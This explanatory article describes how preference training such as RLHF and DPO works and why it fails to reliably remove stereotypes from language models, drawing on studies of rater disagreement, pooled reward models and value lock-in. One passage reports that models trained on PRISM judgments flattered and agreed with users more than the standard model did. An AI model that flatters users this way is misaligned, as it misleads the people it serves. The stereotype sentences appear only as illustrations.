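# Why training on human feedback does not reliably remove bias from language models

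## How preference training works and what counts as bias

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Most of this text comes from the web, where people express prejudices about nations, races, religions and the sexes, and the models reproduce some of these prejudices. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have gone through further training.

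Developers use further training to try to remove the prejudice a language model has learned. Their best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they preferred. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT, and they listed bias among the things they wanted the model to avoid. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it did not do significantly better on two standard tests of bias.

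### One prompt, from web text to a preferred answer

Take the prompt "What are Italians like at work?" and a developer who starts with an untrained model.

In pretraining, the developer feeds the model passages of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next word, and adjusts it to give the actual next word a slightly higher probability. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces a pretrained model, or base model. A base model tends to continue the Italian prompt rather than answer it. The continuation might be a second question, as on a travel site, a joke about long lunches, or an angry reply to that joke. Each has some probability, and chance decides which one appears. Pretraining did not mark any of them as a better response than the others.

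The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers and the developer trains the model to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and this stage used about 13,000 prompts. Afterwards, the model responds to the Italian prompt as an assistant would, but it may still mention the long lunches.

Then people compare the model's answers. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Suppose the model writes in answer A that work habits depend on the trade and the region, and in answer B that Italians are charming but lazy. A labeler picks A, and the prompt, the two answers and the choice make one preference pair. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs for each of about 33,000 prompts.

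The comparison records only that the labeler preferred A to B. If both answers were stereotyped, the milder one would be recorded as the preferred one. Developers also use AI models to make these comparisons, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown.

No developer can pay people to judge every answer a model might give, so the next step is to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer to any prompt a single score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

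P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its scores until the probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 73 of 100 labelers had picked A, the best-fitting difference would be about 1, whether the other 27 had been careless or had thought carefully about their choice. The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, that real preferences violate the formula's assumptions.

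The reinforcement learning begins only at this stage. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities toward answers that score well, so the model gives answers like A more often and answers like B less often. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those that people compared. Without a constraint, a language model optimized hard enough will drift toward high-scoring answers outside that range. The results Lambert lists include repeated text, sudden switches of language and nonsense. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference training, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the score as the new model moves away from it.

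The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Developers estimate it by sampling answers from the new model, comparing each answer's probability under the new model with its probability under the reference model on a logarithmic scale, and averaging the results. If both models give every answer with the same probability, the divergence is zero. In the form that RLHF uses, it grows a lot when the new model often gives answers that the reference model would almost never have given, but comparatively little when the new model drops one of several common answers. The developer multiplies the divergence by a weight, β, and subtracts the product from the reward. The result is a reweighted version of the reference model, which stays close to the original if β is large and can move further from it if β is small.

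*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the model directly on the preference pairs by raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. It uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It keeps the reference model and β, so training still pulls the new model toward its starting point.

RLHF and DPO are forms of preference training, which is one part of post-training, the stages a model goes through after pretraining. The OLMo 2 models, for example, go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Comparing a base model with its finished version therefore measures the combined effect of all these stages. To attribute a change in bias to preference training, researchers need copies of the model from immediately before and after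 that stage. OLMo 2's developers publish copies from every stage.

### Where biased associations come from

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), following earlier research, defines a stereotype as a trait that people broadly associate with a demographic group in a way that reinforces existing social hierarchies. Researchers often test language models for stereotypes with pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". They check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Over many pairs, a model with no overall lean would assign the higher probability to the stereotyped version half the time. Two collections of such pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, appear throughout the research on this subject. In a third test, BBQ, the model answers a question about people in a short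 scene by choosing between a stereotyped answer, an unstereotyped one and "unknown".

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training on the sentence pairs. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has one billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), the lean toward stereotypes rose most sharply within about the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning the basics of the language.

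They suspected that the two go together because both come from which words tend to appear near which others. To check, they sampled the pretraining text and measured, for each pair, how much more often the group's name appeared with the stereotyped word than chance would predict, then did the same for the opposite word. At the start of training, these figures had no relation to the model's preferences. Training ran for well over a hundred thousand steps, and from step 2,000 onward the model leaned more toward the stereotype on pairs with more lopsided counts. The relation held on both collections of sentences and in two families of models.

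This is a correlation, and Yahia and colleagues measured it only in models with one billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. But the way pretraining works strongly suggests an explanation. The training signal does not distinguish facts from slurs, so the same adjustments that teach a model to associate "Italy" with "Rome" also teach it to associate "Italy" with "lazy" if enough people have written that. A developer could not simply turn off the learning of such regularities, because a model without them could not write a sentence.

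### Kinds of bias and kinds of harm

An association inside a model harms people only when it affects the model's output. It can cause harm through descriptions. For example, a chatbot might tell a pupil that Italians are lazy, which lowers the pupil's opinion of Italians. It can also cause harm through decisions. If an employer uses a model to sort job applications, the association can make an applicant with an Italian name miss an interview, even if nobody ever reads anything insulting.

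Bias can also be overt or covert. Overt bias appears when someone names a group and asks about it directly, as in the prompt about Italians at work. Covert bias appears in response to indirect cues, or in tasks that do not seem to be about a group at all. Dialect is the cue that researchers have studied most closely. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), models suggested jobs such as musician or construction worker more often for African American English, and jobs such as teacher or journalist more often for standard American English. They also chose adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid" more often for African American English, and "intelligent" and "brilliant" more often for standard American English. Covert bias can therefore do harm through both descriptions and decisions.

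Preference training can miss covert bias because the standard data format leaves out the comparison that would expose it. Almost any labeler can spot overt bias in an answer like "Italians are charming but lazy" and choose the other answer. But when a model suggests construction work to somebody, the labeler has no reason to object, since construction is a good job. The bias is visible only to someone who compares many answers to prompts that differ only in dialect, and a preference pair holds two answers to the same prompt. Developers could add prompts or instructions aimed at covert bias, but they would have to know what to look for.

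### The claim that bias is hidden and not removed

Researchers saw early on that the pretrained model might limit what feedback could achieve. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists the base model among the method's weaknesses. The base model affects the result both as RLHF's typical starting point and as the reference for the KL penalty. Casper and colleagues described web text as a convenient starting point rather than a principled one. They wrote that models inherit its harmful biases about demographic groups, and that these biases "can persist through RLHF", but they did not measure how much persists. They classed this as a tractable problem that better base models could fix, rather than a fundamental one that would require giving up RLHF.

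Others have gone further. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) ends in the conclusion that feedback training can teach models to "superficially conceal" racism that remains underneath. Put together with what is known about the training, the full claim has four parts:

1. The judgments are partial and dated. They come from particular people at a particular time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this about their own work: the preferences in question were mostly those of their labelers and researchers.
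2. The training pulls the new model toward the pretrained one, through the KL penalty and the choice of starting point.
3. Moving further away costs general ability, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax.
4. So preference training hides biased associations and does not remove them.

The second statement is imprecise because the reference model is not always the pretrained model. Casper and colleagues describe the base model as the usual reference, but InstructGPT's penalty measured drift from the model after supervised fine-tuning, and Rafailov and colleagues recommend the same reference for DPO. In those cases, the pull toward the pretrained model is indirect, and its strength depends on how much fine-tuning changed the pretrained model.

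The inference to the fourth statement is weaker still. The first three statements, if true, give reasons to expect that some bias will remain, but they do not imply that it will be hidden. Training might halve an association everywhere, in direct and indirect questions alike, which would remove part of the bias without concealing the rest. The first three statements also leave out another reason the fourth could be true. Labelers cannot correct covert cases they never see, no matter how representative the labelers are or how small β is.

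If training only hid a bias, the model would clearly improve when someone asks about a group outright, but would improve little or not at all in dialect tests, in decisions, or in measurements of its internal workings. Removing the bias would bring clear improvement on all of these. A bias might also reverse, so that the model favors a group it used to rank lower, which is neither hiding nor removal.

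## How preference judgments differ between people and cultures

Developers have usually collected preference judgments from small groups, such as the contractors hired for InstructGPT. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic published about 169,000 comparisons from 115 people, 28 of whom made most of the comparisons.

Developers often train a reward model on the pooled choices of people who compare model responses, whom many studies call raters. The pooled data doesn't record who made which choice. This loses little if the raters want the same things and differ only through carelessness, but if they want different things, the resulting scores may not match any rater's preferences.

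### What people in five countries preferred

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, compared what people want from a chatbot with what chatbots produce. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, and picked a favorite from four answers to each. One answer was the default output of Meta's model Llama 3.3. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, one at each end of a scale and one in the middle.

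Most prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. The second scale also covers attitudes to outsiders. Survival values are associated with low trust and tolerance, and self-expression values with support for gender equality and openness to foreigners. The survey did not test for bias, but it measured some closely related attitudes.

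People differed a great deal within every country. Most had average scores near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The five countries looked much alike, even though the same scales separate countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because their prompts were about things like travel and public speaking, while the World Values Survey covers God, abortion and national pride.

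Each of 21 models then answered every prompt 20 times, and GPT-4o classified the values in the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell in the region that the models covered. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values.

The 41% is probably a little low because the main analysis excludes every case where someone chose the default Llama answer, which gives less weight to people who like what models usually write. GPT-4o also made some labeling mistakes, and its labels matched the researchers' own 80% to 91% of the time. Neither problem seems large enough to explain why models from competing companies cluster in one corner while people spread across all four.

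### Raters can only choose from the answers they see

Developers usually get the answers for a comparison by sampling a model several times, so raters can express fewer preferences when those answers are similar. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some raters would prefer a reply that draws on their faith. If every reply is secular, they will pick the best secular one, and the data will record a preference for it.

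Among sets of four answers sampled in the ordinary way, only 15% contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. Making the model's word choice more random did not reliably raise these figures, but they rose to 60% and 53% when the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because the presence of one kind of answer in a set makes a second of the same kind less likely.

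To test what a model could learn from each kind of candidate set, the researchers had GPT-4o act as a rater who always favored one value, such as tradition. They trained Llama models on its choices with several methods, including DPO, and compared them with the original models. When the candidates came from ordinary sampling, the trained models showed the chosen value more strongly only about half the time, no better than chance. Using candidates from 21 different models barely helped. With the diverse sets, the trained models showed the value more strongly in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Even a rater who always favors the same value can teach a model little by choosing among nearly identical answers. GPT-4o both picked the training answers and judged the results, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but it judged both conditions.

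Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and the median rater took part in 26 conversations. Raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. At least 10 people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion splits over the same answers. Anthropic's older dataset has only one rater per prompt, so it cannot show whether people disagree about a particular answer. The raters came from a data-labeling platform, and only 2,215 of them belong to subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, so the dataset represents the five populations less well than the YouGov survey does.

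The prompts for the GPT-4o experiment came from an earlier project, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One Llama model fell seven places among raters in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. No model was the first choice of a majority. In the US sample, a given person had a 45% chance of preferring the most popular model to three randomly chosen rivals.

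Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of 100 Americans who choose one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels, all-white panels tended to choose models that the whole population rated higher on average but that non-white people rated lower. A developer who looked only at the average rating would have counted this as an improvement. PRISM's own raters were English-speaking crowdworkers who were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

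### Raters agree about customs more than about offense

How much raters disagree depends on what they are judging. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) gathered 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and native speakers scored about 31,700 answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. A second group scored a sample of those answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.84 for the Chinese raters, 0.86 for the Arab raters and 0.92 for the Japanese raters.

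These figures are very high, but they come from only a few people. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers did the main rating, and one person gave the second opinion for the entire Arab world. Many of the questions also concerned proverbs, customs and other things that people who grew up in a culture tend to know.

Training on judgments of this kind can improve a model. Models trained on CARE did better than models trained on 3 to 17 times as much general preference data. On questions about China, preference training on CARE raised Gemma2-9B's score from 6.49 to 6.89, but raised Mistral-7B's only from 3.53 to 3.61. Guo and colleagues conclude that models that start with more cultural awareness gain more from the training.

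Raters agree far less about what is offensive. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender on scales that included toxicity and stereotypical bias. The model had no safety filtering. Raters of the same answer gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases. This figure somewhat overstates the conflict because it counts one-point differences on a five-point scale, but agreement was still low. For toxicity, alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.38 among both women and men, and it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters.

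Men rated the answers as 20.9% less stereotyped than women did. Political orientation, ethnicity and age made no significant difference to that rating, so most of the disagreement about stereotypes was among people within the same political, ethnic or age group. Raters also found a third of the answers they called emotionally aware to be stereotyped.

Some raters will see kindness in the compliment "Italian women make wonderful mothers," and others will see a stereotype about what women are for. More careful labeling would not resolve this disagreement, because both groups have read the sentence correctly. It also matters whom the sentence is about, since an Italian woman without children may object to it for reasons that would not occur to a rater in Ohio.

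*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) compared how people in 12 countries judge AI misbehavior. Five raters in each country labeled the same 31 short scenes in which an AI system might be misbehaving, for instance by stereotyping someone, for a total of 1,860 labels. The scenes covered 11 questions about what counts as misbehavior, such as whether stereotyping requires an explicit claim about a group. The majority labels of all 12 countries matched on only one question, and on four questions some countries gave opposite labels. When a scene invoked a stereotype, raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria labeled it biased, while raters in the other countries labeled it partly biased or not biased.

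The country differences are less certain than they appear. Claude wrote separate scenes for each country, so a strict label from Nigeria might reflect a harsher scene rather than a stricter rater. With only five raters per country, one person can also change the majority label. Raters from the same country often disagreed, too. Their agreement ranged from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria, and was 0.28 overall, on weighted kappa, which is interpreted much like alpha and gives partial credit for near misses.

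Ayad and colleagues also tested AI models as stand-ins for human judges. The best model reached a weighted kappa of about 0.63 with the human majority labels, well above the agreement among the humans themselves. This is possible because a majority label smooths out individual differences. But the AI judges tended to default to one typical view, and their judgments varied less from country to country than people's did.

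*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when GPT-4o played the part of particular PRISM participants. For each participant, GPT-4o saw four conversations that the real person had held with four models. Across all participants, the simulated ranking of the models matched the human ranking except that the top two were swapped. But GPT-4o identified an individual's favorite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. A developer who replaces human raters with a model like this will reproduce their average preferences fairly well but lose most of the differences between them.

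Automated tests of bias can miss cultural differences too. Ayad and colleagues scored models for implicit stereotyping from 1 to 10, first in conversations with no specified culture and then in conversations set in each of the 12 countries. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 without a specified culture and 5.5 with one. These averages come from an AI judge's scores of nine conversations per condition, and most other models showed smaller gaps.

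### What happens when a developer pools the judgments

Let answer X contain the compliment about Italian mothers, and let answer Y leave it out. Group A supplies 70% of the labels and prefers X 80% of the time. Group B supplies the other 30% and prefers X only 10% of the time. Across all labels, X wins at this rate:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of 59% corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36.

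| | Share of labels | Prefers X | Reward of X minus reward of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 80% | +1.39 |
| Group B | 30% | 10% | −2.20 |
| Pooled | 100% | 59% | +0.36 |

The reward model has learned a mild preference for X that neither group holds. Group A likes X a good deal, and group B dislikes it even more. A population in which everyone was nearly indifferent would have produced the same 0.36. Training then makes X more likely for all users, including those in group B. With a small β, even a mild gap can shift the model's answers a lot. The direction of the learned preference also depends on who did the labeling. If group A had supplied less than 57% of the labels, the reward model would have preferred Y.

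Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied "hidden context", which is anything that influences a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the date, since one person's judgments can change over time. They proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives each answer's average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

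The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose raters rank a joke about lazy Italians, a plain answer and a refusal. 60% of them prefer the responses in that order, and the other 40% like the plain answer best, then the refusal, then the joke. The plain answer wins the Borda count, even though most raters prefer the joke.

- The plain answer beats the joke 40% of the time and the refusal 100% of the time, an average of 70%.
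- The joke beats each of the others 60% of the time, an average of 60%.
- The refusal beats the joke 40% of the time and never beats the plain answer, an average of 20%.

So the plain answer gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the joke. That looks like a good outcome in this case, but if the developer's model had never produced a refusal, raters would have compared only the joke and the plain answer, and the joke would have won 60 to 40. The choice of candidates can therefore decide whether a biased answer gets the top score, even when nobody's opinion of it changes.

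Raters can also exploit the rule. If those who like the joke pretended to prefer the refusal to the plain answer, the plain answer would drop to 40% and the joke would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of Borda voting.

Pooling also loses information about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college, with feedback from mostly well-off users. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. If 80% of users lose 1 point from an extra paragraph about the grants, and 20% gain 50 points because they learn how to pay for college, the average user gains 9.2 points, but users prefer the answer without the paragraph by 80 to 20.

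If most raters find an offensive remark slightly amusing and a few find it degrading, the remark can win most comparisons even when it does more harm than good on average. This happens because a comparison records the same result whether a rater barely prefers one answer or is appalled by the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone, however many there are, do not always contain enough information to recover the average benefit, so a better method of fitting the reward model would not fully solve the problem.

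They also showed that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the pooled scores rank the answers correctly under fairly mild conditions. That assumption is reasonable for tired or careless raters, but it doesn't fit prejudice, where opinion splits over some answers much more than others.

### Recruiting more varied raters

Using a more varied group of raters helps to some extent. In the example with the two groups, a larger share of labels from group B would stop the compliment from winning. PRISM-X offers some evidence from real users. Two years after the original study, the researchers brought back 530 participants from 52 countries and had them chat with four unidentified models. One was a standard eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta had already put through its own preference training. Another was the same model after further DPO training on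 the pooled PRISM judgments. Participants chose the pooled model's first response 28.5% of the time and the standard model's 22.0%. But the pooled model wrote longer answers, and its advantage shrank considerably once the researchers accounted for length.

Even with more varied raters, the developer still gets only one score per answer. Suppose two groups of raters, A and B, disagree about whether answer X is better than answer Y. If each group supplied half the labels and X won 45% of the time, the reward model would learn a mild preference for Y, which neither group holds. No mix of the two groups would produce a score that shows this disagreement.

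Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that a question can have more than one good answer, using Malaysia as their case. For example, the country's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah and Sarawak on Borneo. Either date can be a good answer, depending on who is asking. The researchers gave 107 prompts on local matters to 20 participants from Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous communities. Three participants judged three answers to each prompt and could accept any number of them. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more judges. A rule that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the others.

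The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers backed by a majority. The study therefore shows that people often accept several answers when the format allows it, but the 79% cannot show that cultural background shaped their choices. A standard reward model also does not keep only a winner, since it can give two good answers similar scores. Chua and colleagues are right that a varied pool of raters does not help if the developer averages out their disagreements, but the arithmetic of averaging supports this better than their data do.

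### Methods that keep the disagreement

A developer could instead fit a separate model to each group or person. PRISM-X tested this with a third version of Llama, which learned a small set of numbers for each participant from their earlier judgments. Participants chose its first response 31.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the pooled version. After whole conversations, they rated it only 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the difference in first-place rankings was not significant.

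Personalization may be able to do better than this. The median PRISM participant supplied only 19 comparisons, between candidate answers that Zhang and colleagues found too similar to teach a model about values. Community Alignment would be a fairer test because it has a median of 67 comparisons per person and more varied candidates.

For bias, the small gain matters less than the risk that a model fitted closely to one person's tastes could learn that person's prejudices too. The user might be satisfied with a chatbot that tells jokes about lazy Italians or marks down Italian applicants, because the people it harms are not the ones rating it. Both versions trained on PRISM judgments flattered and agreed with users more than the standard model did, and participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more flattery and agreement. PRISM-X did not measure bias, so how often a model would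 learn a user's prejudices is unknown.

Training separate models on the judgments of different groups raises a similar question of whose model to use. When Ali and colleagues did this, the differences in toxicity and emotional awareness were modest, at 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points between the paired groups. How they combined the ratings had a larger effect. A model trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than one trained on majority votes. Some of that may come from having more training data, since a majority vote condenses several ratings into one label. The model trained on every rating also still gives everyone the same answers, so users do not see the disagreement in its training data.

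The distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues changes the reward model so that it gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version the range is a bell curve, and the model learns its center and width. Training adjusts the curves until they predict the recorded choices. When raters split over an answer in a way that a single score cannot explain, the curve for that answer becomes wide. A summary figure, r², is the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers and not from hidden context.

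The method was tested on Anthropic's dataset, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. It detected that the raters were following different standards. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, but it fell to 0.53 when the two were combined without labels showing which was which.

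They then used the spread to make the scoring more cautious, and tested it on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A second version of the distributional model did so for 13.4% when each answer was judged by the low end of its range of scores. It was about as good at recognizing helpful answers, at 66.2% against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement depended on using the low end of the range, because the same model's ordinary scores favored the harmful answer for 32.1% of the prompts. These figures describe reward models, not finished chatbots.

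None of these studies tested pessimistic scoring on stereotypes, but the example of the Italian mothers suggests what it would do. If both groups found answer Y unremarkable, Y would have a narrow range. Answer X, which group A likes and group B strongly dislikes, would have a wide range extending lower than Y's, so Y would rank higher even though group B supplied only 30% of the labels.

The same rule would help any minority with strong enough objections. Some raters object to any friendly mention of a same-sex couple, and their ratings would also widen the range for such answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer can use the width of the range to see where raters disagree, but still has to decide whose objections should count.

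## How preference judgments change over time

A preference pair records what one rater chose on one day, under one set of instructions. Suppose a rater in 2022 preferred an answer that included a compliment about Italian mothers. By 2026 that choice could be out of date because the rater has changed their mind, because most people now view the compliment differently, or because the developer now tells raters to reject such remarks. In each case, the pair and a reward model fitted to it stay the same.

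### One person's answers from day to day

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how steady individual moral judgments are. They showed people pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five planned sessions. The sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, so the study captures change over days.

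Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients' positions shuffled so that people would not recognize them. Someone who finished all five sessions therefore answered each of the six ten times. The researchers counted how often each person departed from their own more common answer. On average, this happened 6% to 20% of the time. People did this least often when nearly all the facts favored one patient.

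These figures represent more inconsistency than they appear to. Someone who chose by coin flip all ten times would depart from their own majority answer only about 38% of the time, because whichever side came up more often counts as the majority. A rate of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to pure chance.

It is harder to say how much of this switching is a change of mind, partly because the measure pools repeats from different days with repeats from the same 22-minute session, when a real change of moral view is unlikely. Keswani and colleagues argue that the switching is more than random noise, because it was more common in comparisons that a person found hard and among people who weighed more of the facts. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person with fixed underlying scores will still choose differently on repeats when two scores are close. Fixed preferences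 plus some carelessness would also produce more switching on hard comparisons.

Better evidence comes from simple statistical models that the researchers fitted for each person and session to predict choices from the eight facts. They checked how often a person's models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, after allowing for chance. Agreement was lower for sessions further apart, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. When the researchers split the participants at the median, 147 people were steady in both their answers and their fitted models, 153 were unsteady in both, and 104 were steady in only one.

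They also trained the kinds of model a developer might use. For each person, they trained a small neural network on that person's choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, much as DPO does. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady in both respects than for people who were steady in both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers, but that model predicted every group's choices less accurately than the individual networks did.

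In the most informative test, the researchers trained each network on one session and tested it on the later ones. If people were merely careless, the network should make about as many mistakes a week later as the next day. For the people who were unsteady in both respects, networks trained on the first, third or fourth session made more mistakes as people answered more questions. The increase for networks trained on the second session fell just short of statistical significance. These people's choices therefore changed within days, though the cause could be fatigue after up to 300 questions rather than a new moral view.

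Keswani and colleagues ask whether developers should train on a person's earlier answers, later answers, some average, or none of them when those answers change. People who gave steady answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make the later answers better, or they may have grown tired, which would make the earlier ones better. The recorded choices look the same either way, so the researchers conclude that developers also need people's reasons, which a standard preference pair does not contain.

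The study did not test judgments of prejudice. However, answers were least stable when the choice was close, as it is for many raters judging a mild stereotype.

### Shifts in a society's norms

Norms usually shift over decades. American newspapers still sorted job advertisements into columns for men and women in the 1960s, and a model trained on the preferences of that decade's readers would probably have done the same.

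In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that today's preferences have blind spots too, and that training AI on them could make the blind spots last. They worry about a loop in which developers train a model on people's current judgments, many people talk with the model, their views move toward the model's, and the next round of judgments reflects this change. They call the result value lock-in, in which biased values and beliefs become entrenched across a society.

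A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the loop could work. Suppose 60% of people find a joke about lazy Italians acceptable, and without chatbots this would fall by 2 points a year. Suppose also that chatbots pull opinion a fifth of the way toward the view in their training data:

acceptance next year = 0.8 × (acceptance this year − 2) + 0.2 × acceptance in the training data

If the developer never updates the 60% in the training data, acceptance falls more slowly each year and levels off at 52%. If the developer collects new labels every year, acceptance keeps falling, but by 1.6 points a year instead of 2. With a pull of one-fiftieth instead of one-fifth, acceptance would keep falling even with the outdated data. The argument therefore depends heavily on how strongly chatbots influence opinion. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), cited by Qiu and colleagues,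 writing with an opinionated language model changed people's views. The experiment shows that a pull exists but does not give a yearly rate.

To study the problem, Qiu and colleagues assembled 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents, almost all of it in English. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they took two Llama 3 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, and trained them further on that century's texts. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of their time. A set of 5,104 questions measures a model's values on 19 dimensions. Qiu and colleagues then set three tasks, in which every step moves forward by one century:

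- In PG-Follow, an AI model receives each century's preferences as they arrive, and it scores well if its values stay close to that century's.
- In PG-Predict, the AI model receives the same information but scores higher the closer its values come to those of later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, the historical model also trains on the AI model's answers, so each influences the other. The score depends on how close the simulated society comes to the values of later centuries.

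A method could score perfectly on PG-Follow and still contribute to lock-in, because it would reflect people's existing values back to them. Qiu and colleagues therefore think it is not enough for a model to keep up with current judgments.

Qiu and colleagues compared retraining on each century's preferences with projecting the trend forward and training on the projection. If support for an answer had risen from 40% to 50% over a century, for example, a straight-line projection would put it at 60% in the next. On PG-Predict with DPO, plain retraining scored 31.7 and the more elaborate of two projection methods scored 30.1. With RLHF, plain retraining scored 23.3 and the elaborate method scored 29.5. On PG-Coevolve with DPO, the elaborate method scored 39.0 and plain retraining scored 36.7. The simpler projection method never scored highest, and some runs ruined the model's ability to follow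 instructions. The researchers call these results exploratory.

The historical models are also a weak substitute for historical people. Llama 3 was trained on modern web text before any medieval text, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models have limited ability to reflect past trends in values. They describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress, but PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve both treat later values as better, so a 16th-century model that anticipated 19th-century race science would receive some credit for it.

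### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating people's preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, and that these preferences can drift or change as people learn, reflect, adapt to their circumstances, or deliberately take up a new way of life.

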